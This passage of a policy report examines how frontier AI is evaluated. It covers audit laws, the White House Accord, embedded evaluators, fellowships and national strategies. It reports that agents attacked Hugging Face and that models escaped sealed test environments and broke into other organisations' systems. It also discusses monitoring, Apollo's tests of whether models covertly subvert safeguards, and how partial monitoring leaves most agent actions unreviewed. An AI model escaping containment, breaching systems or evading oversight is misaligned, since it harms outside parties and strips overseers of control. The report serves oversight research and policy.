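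The House bill covered by Roll Call would put CAISSI into law. That could make the institute harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop the White House from influencing its reports. A fixed term for the director might not prevent this either. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, after a weak jobs report. The bureau still kept publishing its figures on dates announced in advance. If an evaluation institute also announced its publication dates, it could still face pressure over what it wrote, but a missing report would be obvious on the day it was due.

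## Private assessors under public rules

An evaluation institute with at most a few hundred staff cannot inspect every AI company. Some governments are therefore leaving part of the work to private organisations and writing rules about who may do it or which companies must have it done. Most of these rules are voluntary or will not apply until 2028. For now, the most detailed terms are in contracts between developers and the assessors they give access to.

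### Four arrangements

A developer can hire a testing firm. It can also let outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months, which is called embedded evaluation. A state can accredit assessors after checking that they are competent and free of conflicts of interest. The government can also fund a research centre that is not allowed to take money from developers.

| Arrangement | Who usually pays | Main weakness |
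|---|---|---|
| Hired by the developer | The developer | The developer can choose someone else next time |
| Embedded in the developer | The developer, or the assessor's own funders | The developer decides what the assessor can see |
| Accredited by the state | The developer | Accreditation does not guarantee access |
| Publicly funded research centre | The government | The centre depends on officials it may have to criticise |

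These arrangements can overlap, since a developer may hire, pay and drop an assessor that the state has accredited.

Outsiders can also review a developer's work without working inside the company. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR updated its review and listed the differences between the two versions, so readers could see how its opinion had changed. But a reviewer of a company's report starts from what the company chose to write.

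### Laws in California and Illinois, and a British plan

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on private assessors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs).

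The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, so no IVOs exist yet. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge that company "reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons such as false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

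Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original text for five years. The designation applies to the assessor and is not an endorsement of any model.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, though an early draft gave them a strong reason to. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that, under that draft, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A weak audit therefore cannot create that presumption, but developers also have less reason to buy audits. If an audit costs $1 million and reduces a developer's expected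 legal losses by $300,000, the developer will not buy it for legal reasons alone.

Illinois' SB 315 directly creates demand for auditors by providing for annual independent audits from 2028. But a developer that must have an auditor may look for a lenient one, so the rules also need to define who qualifies. The supply of auditors is also a problem. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of an early draft of AB 1405.

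In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government starts with assessors. It plans a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills they need, which could later support certification or registration. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Starting with assessors is sensible while technical standards are unfinished, but the roadmap does not oblige any developer to hire an assessor or give one access.

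### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to four layers of control:

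- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended";
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The third commitment is weaker than it sounds because the company decides what its monitoring is intended to do. If a developer designs its monitoring to review 5% of its agents' actions, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended, even though nobody reviews the other 95%. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments mentions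 publishing them.

The companies met administration officials on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check.

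### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories already have assessors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both described giving evaluators access like an employee's.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access matters. Tests of the finished model could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these risks. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face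 attack supports the argument.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Its six members have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive.

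Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. El Badil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An outsider who reads that Anthropic "works with independent evaluators" should therefore ask which tier those evaluators are in.

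OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
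| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo Research tests specific claims about safety. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state why it considers its models safe and that evaluators try to confirm or refute each claim. One claim at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. A single clear case in the logs would refute this, but if Apollo finds none, that supports the claim only to the extent that the logs are complete.

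The wording of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also affects what Apollo can report. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was off for two weeks, Apollo may not publish this until it has established the fact independently, perhaps from the logs, or OpenAI has formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, along with a rule that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

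Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

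Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) questions whether the assessors are independent, because OpenAI often approves the members of their teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article cites come largely from OpenAI and the assessors.

The most important difference between the two companies is what assessors can see when an unforeseen question comes up. At Anthropic, METR can generally see any material that isn't on a list of exclusions, whereas assessors at OpenAI can generally see only what the parties have agreed. METR's terms at Anthropic suit an investigation better, because a list drawn up in advance is unlikely to include an unexpected problem. OpenAI's narrower terms may be enough to check a particular claim.

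Even so, the new programme is a big improvement on what outsiders had before. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, who spent six days at OpenAI. Those researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

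### Liu's federally funded assessors

Both companies could still end these arrangements. A publicly funded assessor would not depend on the companies for income. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposes using one kind of public assessor to strengthen Executive Order 14409, the June order on testing models' hacking ability.

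She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, no outside expert could notice. She wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres are private organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

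The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not rely on developers for money and have no stake in whether a model qualifies. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an assessor examines the service and an agency decides whether to authorise it. However, cloud companies usually pay their FedRAMP assessors, and she wants to avoid that dependence.

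Her plan deals better with pressure from developers than from the government. The Defense Department, which would designate the assessors, includes the NSA. The NSA also sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on her list. A centre that found a serious fault in the NSA's benchmark would have to criticise an important customer. The government could reduce this problem by having another department choose the assessors, or by letting them report disagreements directly to the congressional intelligence committees.

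Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but argues that this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That answers the objection about setting up a new organisation. It doesn't account for the resources needed to keep it running, since staff can't do their other defence work while they check AI benchmarks.

The delay Liu's plan would cause depends on what the assessors check. They could examine the benchmark before any model arrived, which would add no time to the order's 30-day access period, and correcting a fault then would improve every later test. Checking each result is harder to fit in. If the NSA needed 25 days and the centre another ten, they would finish five days late. They could work at the same time, but only if the centre had enough staff ready whenever a developer submitted a model. The strongest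 version of the plan would therefore start with the benchmark and recheck only results close to the threshold.

Her other proposal would cost much less. The order's "trusted partners" get models early, but there are no published criteria for choosing them. Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that a company runs a service that many hospitals depend on and can install urgent patches within two days. A water utility could then see whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to favour a friendly company. Attackers would learn very little from criteria this general.

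### When a developer limits access or dismisses its assessor

Suppose an assessor working inside a developer learns that the monitoring program was off for two weeks and asks for the logs. The developer refuses, citing security, and then ends the investigation by not renewing the assessor's contract, though the assessor may have done nothing wrong.

SB 813 would ban fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but a developer could still punish a harsh report by taking its business elsewhere. If a testing firm earns its $6 million annual income from three developers who pay equally, a harsh report on one of them could cost it $2 million a year.

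Other business between the two companies makes this worse. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture probably wouldn't meet. An assessor that hopes to be bought by a company it assesses also has a reason to please that company. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down.

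A nonprofit with its own money depends less on the developers it assesses. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single developer can bankrupt it by no longer using it as an assessor. Few other assessors could raise as much. METR still needs developers to give it access, though, and its donors may have preferences of their own.

One solution is to pay assessors from a shared fund. Five developers could each contribute $4 million a year, and an independent board could assign assessors to them for three-year terms. A developer would save no money by refusing to cooperate, and an assessor would not lose its fee for writing a critical report. The board would have a lot of power, so its members should not come mainly from the companies.

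Rules on how assessors are paid cannot give them access to a developer's records. An audit law would have to give assessors a right to specified records, such as training logs and monitoring reports, with a quick appeal to a regulator when a developer objects. It could also require developers to give the regulator written reasons for dismissing an assessor and allow the assessor to reply. Accreditation alone would discipline assessors rather than developers, because California can suspend an independent verification organization (IVO), but SB 813 gives it no penalty for a developer that obstructs one.

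Liability could make developers more willing to cooperate with assessors, or less. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If courts treated a refusal to give access as evidence of carelessness, developers would have a reason to cooperate. But if everything an assessor wrote down could be used against the developer, its lawyers would want the assessor to see as little as possible. A law could let courts use the assessor's published findings while protecting its working notes, except where the developer had concealed a danger.

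### When a test causes harm

Assessors can cause damage when they test models. During tests by the security firm Irregular, models from Meta and Google entered the systems of outside companies. Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which its models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and then broke into other organisations' systems.

Responsibility depends on the cause. If the assessor left a connection open by mistake, the assessor is probably mostly to blame. If the environment met the agreed specification and the model found an unknown flaw in it, the developer may be more responsible, especially if it knew more about the model's abilities than it had told the assessor. If the developer approved a weak design, both may be at fault. The company whose network the model entered took no part in these decisions and may not have the evidence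 to prove what happened.

Suppose a firm charges $2 million to test a developer's model, and during the test the model breaks into a stranger's network and causes $30 million in damage. If only the testing firm is liable and it has $5 million in assets, the victim loses $25 million and other firms may stop testing dangerous models. If only the developer is liable, the testing firm has less reason to check its barriers. A better rule would let the victim claim the full amount from the developer, which could then recover a share from the testing firm based on how much the firm was at fault. The firm could insure against paying that share, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect the test environment beforehand.

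Accreditation could prevent some of these accidents. A state could require assessors to prove that their test environments are isolated, to have someone ready to shut a test down, and to report any escape within a day. California's planned grounds for suspending an IVO include cybersecurity lapses, which might cover a poorly isolated test, though the agency has not yet written the details. Assessors also have to protect themselves from intruders. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, and said it believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

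A fixed fee rewards a firm for finishing quickly, but checking the barriers around a test takes time. The contract could set a separate fee for that check and forbid the test to start until someone outside the project had approved the check's results. The developer should not be able to waive the check to meet a release date.

Neither the developer nor the firm that ran the test should be the sole investigator of an accident. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents while also working inside the company. Working there gives METR useful access, but it may be reluctant to damage a relationship it needs. A regulator could appoint the investigator instead, much as governments investigate plane crashes separately from the airline and the manufacturer. It could also require the developer and the testing firm to preserve their logs.

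## Fellowships and temporary staff

Research consortia, evaluation institutes, private assessors and AI companies all compete for the small number of people who can test a frontier model. Governments are at a disadvantage because they usually pay less and hire slowly, and security clearances add to the delay. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that university staff who run a federal cybersecurity scholarship want the government to shorten clearance times and make hiring more predictable.

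A fellowship can ease these problems because an agency can take on a visitor for a year without creating a permanent post, and a university or nonprofit can keep paying the visitor's salary. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), a review by Congress's audit agency, NSF already borrows staff who usually stay on their home institution's payroll. Fellowships for doctoral students also increase the supply of trained people, though only after several years.

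### Scholars and grant managers

Kraprayoon, who wrote his memo during a part-time policy fellowship, wants NSF to launch an AI Frontier Science Fellowship with two tracks. Frontier Scholars would be doctoral and postdoctoral researchers working on AI security and reliability, and would get funding, computing power and placements in government laboratories and agencies. Rapid Grant Program Managers would serve fixed terms and award small, fast grants. Those who did well could become full programme managers at NSF or DARPA.

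He estimates the cost at about $40 million a year, including the grants, and suggests starting with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million. He doesn't divide the budget between the tracks, so any estimate of what it would buy needs assumptions.

NSF's main graduate fellowship paid a stipend of $37,000 in 2025, plus $16,000 to the university. Another $22,000 for computing and travel would bring a doctoral scholar's cost to $75,000 a year. If a postdoctoral scholar costs $125,000 a year and the programme has equal numbers of each, the average is $100,000 per scholar. In this example, scholars and grants each get 45% of the budget, 5% pays for managers at $200,000 each, and the remaining 5% covers administration. NSF's 2024 rules capped its EAGER fast grants at $300,000, but the last column is based on grants of $100,000.

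| Yearly budget | Scholars | Managers | Grants at $300,000 | Or grants at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 180 | 10 | 60 | 180 |
| $10 million | 45 | 2 | 15 | 45 |
| $5 million | 22 | 1 | 7 | 22 |

If each scholar stays for three years, the full programme could admit 60 a year. A pilot with one-time funding of $5 million could support only seven scholars for three years.

Kraprayoon suggests taking the pilot's money from NSF's existing graduate fellowships. An ordinary fellowship costs $53,000 a year, so $10 million would fund about 190 fellows for a year. Other fields of science would therefore lose a good deal, possibly while NSF was also absorbing the president's proposed budget cut.

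### How well the fast grants worked

The evidence for the grant managers comes from NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER), which let NSF staff fund risky ideas without outside review from 1990 to 2006. It made 4,972 awards worth $284 million in total.

*Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes an evaluation that NSF commissioned. The evaluators interviewed 20 NSF programme managers, analysed citations and patents, and surveyed more than 4,000 grant holders, of whom 80% replied. They concluded that more than 10% of the projects had led to transformative results.

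They had no single test for "transformative". Broadly, it meant research that went beyond accepted theories and methods, and they described the greatest successes as creating new fields. To find examples, analysts started with projects that the grant holder or an NSF programme director considered transformative, then checked citations and other documents. One grant supported early work on detecting DNA with a tiny pore, and that work became the basis of a new way to sequence genes.

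Ten per cent of the awards would be about 500 projects. Wagner and Alexander describe five in detail and don't say how many citations a project needed to count. They had no control group. The 3% baseline they compare the result with is the share of projects that a National Academies report expected to be transformative, and nobody had measured it among ordinary NSF grants. The case studies are good evidence that small grants can start important research, but much weaker evidence that small grants do so more often than large ones.

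Lang (2024), whose proposal *Micro-ARPAs* is behind Kraprayoon's manager track, is as enthusiastic about SGER as Kraprayoon is. Wagner and Alexander also judged SGER highly successful, but its high success rate worried them because they suspected that managers had avoided real risks and chosen projects that were likely to work.

Their evaluation also found that the grants were usually too short to train students, so fast grants could not replace the scholars track. The best projects tended to grow out of discussions between a researcher and a knowledgeable programme director, which raises doubt about giving the job to a new PhD. Lang expects early-career managers to do at least as well as experienced ones. He bases this on running similar grants at the Experiment Foundation, but gives no figures.

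The case for dedicated managers is stronger. NSF staff could have spent up to 5% of the agency's budget on SGER, but a 2001 review found they spent about 0.6%. Lang reports that SGER's successors, EAGER and RAPID, have recently received just over 1% of NSF's award budget. He thinks programme officers neglect small grants because they are busy with large ones. If he is right, a manager with no other duties would solve the problem.

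### CyberCorps and the hiring freeze

Kraprayoon's model for training people is CyberCorps, which pays for up to three years of a student's cybersecurity degree. In return, the graduate works for the government for as long as the scholarship lasted. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2024) gives a placement rate of 94%. Of the graduates who started their first job between 2012 and October 2023, 83% did so within six months of graduating.

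It is much less clear how many stay. The federal personnel office surveyed people who had finished their required service one to eight years earlier. About 31% were still in their first position, while 49% had left it after two or three years, roughly when many would have been free to leave. Some of those who left probably moved to other government jobs, so the survey doesn't measure how many left public service. GAO found that earlier surveys had response rates of only 32% to 50%, too low to calculate retention.

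The high placement rate also depended on agencies continuing to hire. In 2025 the Trump administration froze federal hiring, and agencies including NASA withdrew job offers from CyberCorps students. Graduates have 18 months to find an approved job before the scholarship becomes a loan. Work for government contractors did not count as an approved job. In *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025), one student told Route Fifty that they faced $150,000 of new debt. In November the federal personnel office planned a "mass deferment" of the deadlines, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025).

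Kraprayoon doesn't say whether his scholars would owe the government any service. If they did, their contracts should suspend the obligation whenever agencies stop hiring. The contracts could also let scholars fulfill it by working at a university or a nonprofit assessor.

NSF has since renamed the scheme CyberAICorps and extended it to the security of AI systems. NSF announced the first awards from a competition in the 2026 fiscal year. The scheme is the closest existing programme to the scholars track, but it mainly prepares students for government cybersecurity jobs. NSF does not appear to have funded Kraprayoon's fellowship, and S. 3952, the Senate's AI bill, would not create it.

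### Britain's grants and an American failure

UK AISI also pays outside researchers. In 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. The same year it launched the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million, offering up to £1 million per project as well as computing power. These grants are much larger than SGER's, and researchers can stay at their own institutions.

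Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, is one of the Alignment Project's backers. Its contribution provides money and computing power that AISI would otherwise have to find, but AISI has to keep grant decisions separate from its findings on Anthropic's models.

AISI also brings in academics part-time or on secondment, a temporary posting to another organisation. Christopher Summerfield, for example, has been a research director there while also a professor at Oxford. This gives AISI senior expertise without requiring professors to give up secure jobs.

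A temporary scheme can also fail because managers won't release their staff or agencies lose interest. A US programme let federal cybersecurity employees work at another agency for six to 12 months. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that 634 people applied and only eight completed a placement. Some applicants were ineligible, and the personnel office has effectively halted the programme because its priorities changed. Kraprayoon's scholars would therefore need agencies that had agreed in advance to host them.

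### When someone else pays the fellow

Suppose an AI company pays the salary of a fellow who spends a year testing unreleased models at CAISSI, the American evaluation institute. She would have a reason to be lenient with her employer's model, and she could judge a rival's model too harshly or take its secrets back to her employer. She could still help write general testing software if somebody outside the company reviewed it.

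A donor's interests can be harder to see. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which was financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. These ties don't show that any fellow acted on a donor's behalf, but an agency should know whether a fellow's donor has strong views on AI risk or investments in AI companies before it assigns the fellow to a test.

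A ban on private money would remove the problem, but it would also exclude people the government cannot afford. A pooled fund could be a compromise if the agency chooses the fellows and no donor knows in advance whom its money will support.

The most difficult case is a fellow who is about to join the developer she is testing. She may soften her findings well before she has an offer because she hopes for one. Federal ethics law bars government employees from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. GAO notes that federal ethics law also covers the staff NSF borrows from universities, although they are not federal employees. It may not cover other fellows.

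An institute could also make fellows wait before joining a company whose models they have tested. Paying them during a six-month wait, at a salary of $200,000 a year, would cost $100,000 per departure. Ten departures a year would use a tenth of CAISSI's budget. An unpaid wait would cost the institute nothing, but it would discourage applicants, since many of the jobs fellows will want next are at AI developers. A cheaper rule would require fellows to report job talks immediately and stop work on that company's models.

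### What section 303 would change

Section 303 of the U.S. Senate bill S. 3952 sets rules for "temporary fellows", defined as people who work for an agency without being federal employees, including contractors and consultants. Before a fellow does any AI work under the bill, she and the head of the agency must certify that she will not perform "inherently governmental functions", which the law reserves for officials. The agency then has 30 days to send a copy of the certification to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees.

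The agency's inspector general would also audit its use of fellows every year. The audit would record how many there are, what they do, who pays them and whether they and the agency are following the rules.

The certification could be a problem for Kraprayoon's grant managers, because the legal definition of inherently governmental functions includes controlling and disbursing federal money. NSF could avoid the problem by hiring the managers as federal employees on fixed terms, but would have to offer government pay. Section 303 applies only to work under S. 3952, so it might not cover a fellowship that NSF created separately, though the existing limits on who may commit federal money would still apply.

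Fellows can probably run tests and draft the results, as long as an official makes the decisions. A fellow paid by one developer could therefore test a rival's model without breaking section 303. The inspector general's audit would record who paid her, but perhaps only after she had left, and the section does not require anyone to publish it.

The audit would also miss some important interests. It must list whoever pays a fellow for her work at the agency, but it might name only the nonprofit that pays her and not the donor that funds the nonprofit. It need not mention her shares in a developer or a job offer. The section sets no waiting period before a fellow joins a company and no penalty of its own for breaking the rules. It also would not cover fellows in congressional offices, because it defines agencies to include only the executive branch and independent regulators.

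The bill's sponsors could close much of this gap by applying federal employee ethics rules to every fellow who tests models, and by requiring fellows to disclose their funders, investments and negotiations with prospective employers before they get access to a model.

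## How national AI research strategies compare

The Senate's rules on fellows would apply only to American agencies. Other governments decide for themselves what their evaluation bodies are for and what powers they have, some through a strategy and some through law. Seven points make the most difference to a joint public-private body:

- which department it belongs to, and whether a law defines its job;
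- how much money it has;
- whether it can demand access to a model;
- whether its work covers emergent behaviour, infrastructure and agents;
- what companies contribute and decide;
- how it recruits or borrows specialists;
- whether it has to publish what it finds.

Access to models matters most in practice, because money and staff cannot make up for a lack of it. The comparison leaves out access terms for the countries marked with a dash.

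| Jurisdiction | Institute in the international network | Access to models | Notable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | By voluntary agreement | Has published evaluations of Chinese models |
| United Kingdom | AISI, in the science department | By voluntary agreement | Coordinates the network |
| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office | Compulsory powers since August 2026 | Combines regulation with evaluation |
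| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Company pledges | Argues for openness about test methods |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Company pledges, plus the Commission's powers | Advises evaluators with few resources |
| Japan | National institute | – | Takes part in the network's work on methods |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | – | Led joint tests of agents on fraud and data leaks |
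| South Korea | National institute | – | Seoul was the site of the network's 2026 meeting |
| Australia | National institute | – | Published the network's guidance |
| India | None | – | Hosted the AI Impact Summit, a venue for the network's talks |
| China | None | – | Its developers release open models that foreign institutes can test |

### Three American documents

The Biden administration's national plan for AI research, published in May 2023 and reproduced in AGORA's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), kept eight strategies from earlier plans and added one on international collaboration. Four of the nine bear directly on public-private bodies: safety and security, standards and benchmarks, the research workforce, and public-private partnerships. The plan gave the government responsibility for "challenges that other sectors will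 not address on their own". Kraprayoon made much the same argument two years later.

The 2023 plan also anticipated his first research problem. It called for theoretical work on how generative AI functions and on its "emerging properties", and noted that researchers had no unified theory of how AI systems perform. None of its nine strategies dealt mainly with agents or with protecting model weights. The plan came out two months after GPT-4, when few companies were selling agents.

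The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists tasks for federal agencies. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* points out that its main items are only proposals, limited to the tools available to the federal government. The administration said it aimed to win a global race in AI, largely by removing rules and building infrastructure.

Even so, the section on research is close to Kraprayoon's memo. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the administration acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It wanted breakthroughs in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack because, it said, the military cannot fully use systems it cannot predict.

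The Action Plan proposed other joint arrangements besides the DARPA programme with CAISI and NSF, including a hackathon in which academics would look for security flaws in AI systems, and test sites for agriculture, transport and health care. CAISI would also bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods. The plan directed agencies to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers, but it did not propose a fellowship like Kraprayoon's.

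The two plans differ most on which harms they address. The 2023 plan devoted a strategy to ethical, legal and social questions, including fairness and privacy. The Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. A researcher who wanted to test whether a hospital's triage software treats some groups of patients worse than others could have cited the 2023 plan in her grant application, but would find much less support in the Action Plan.

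In August 2026 the White House released a third document, the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). Congress requires such a strategy after each National Security Strategy. The document lists 14 critical technologies. One is AI and autonomy, which it divides into 12 subfields.

All three of Kraprayoon's problems appear in the lists. "Interpretability and control" covers part of emergent behaviour, while "adversarial robustness and AI security" and "computing supply chain security and assurance" cover much of infrastructure. Agents come under "multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence" and "autonomous agent identification and authentication".

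The strategy lists technologies without distinguishing between building them and testing them. An agency could satisfy the entry on multi-agent systems by developing drones that fight in groups, without studying what happens when ten hospitals' AI purchasing agents compete for gloves. The strategy also sets no budget for any of the subfields.

The White House wants agencies to fund research that companies have little incentive to do, and to form public-private partnerships for the early and middle stages of development. It recommends using other transaction agreements, which Kraprayoon also favours, and making cooperative research agreements with federal laboratories easier to set up.

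The White House also recommends paying by milestone, with several competitors at the start and fewer at each stage. Suppose an agency wants software that identifies AI agents reliably. It pays three teams $1 million each for a prototype, then the best two $3 million each for a trial, then the winner $5 million to finish the product. This costs $14 million, compared with $27 million for funding all three teams to the end, and the agency still has a second team if the first one fails the trial. The method works badly for open questions about emergent behaviour, because nobody can define a fair milestone before the discovery is made.

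The staffing section also resembles Kraprayoon's plan. It supports fellowships that place people temporarily in federal laboratories and agencies, scholarships that graduates repay through public service, and borrowing experts from other employers. These schemes depend on agencies being able to hire, as the CyberCorps students found in 2025.

### Whether the 2023 plan has a successor

The consultation that Kraprayoon answered was supposed to lead to a replacement for the 2023 plan, and the Action Plan called that replacement "forthcoming". Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* on August 20, 2026 that OSTP, the White House science office, had not yet delivered an AI plan that was due.

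The new strategy's AI subfields omit open-weight models, and Stan expected a forthcoming plan to settle their status. Stan was probably referring to one of the follow-on plans, not the replacement for the 2023 plan. The strategy commits OSTP and the National Security Council to coordinating a more detailed plan for each critical technology, and MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* also describes these plans. The replacement for the 2023 plan originated in the April 2025 consultation and has a wider purpose, to guide federal AI research as a whole for three to five years.

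The replacement does not appear to have been published either. In late June 2026, the website of NITRD, the office that ran the consultation, still described the replacement in the future tense. In early October, the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, featured the Action Plan and a series of executive orders, but not a new plan. The government could have released one elsewhere.

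OSTP could still meet both commitments with one document. The National Security Council would then help write the plan for civilian research, and hospitals' problems might get less attention than the Pentagon's. The Super Intelligence Force may also finish before OSTP does. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to settle the federal government's responsibilities, according to 24 Chasa's *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*. That period ends on February 1, 2027, counting from the October 4 announcement.

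For now, an NSF official who wants to fund research on purchasing agents can cite three documents: the 2023 plan, which the administration has said it will replace; a list of proposals; and a strategy on national security. A university deciding whether to hire a team for five years can't infer much from them about what the government will pay for in 2029.

### What American agencies have carried out

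The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked progress on the Action Plan's 103 recommendations. By August 27, 2026, agencies had completed a public output, such as a guideline or a report, for seven. They had partly carried out 54 and were still working on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify progress on the other 33 from public information, though some of that work may be secret.

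Agencies did best on tasks they could complete by publishing a document. On infrastructure, NIST issued a first draft that analyses threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. A presidential memorandum directed agencies to plan high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of results that required construction, congressional funding or agreements with other parties.

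The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and other tools, has supported more than 600 research teams, using contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organisations. Companies will evidently contribute to a shared public pool, though they can give computing credits more easily than access to an unreleased model.

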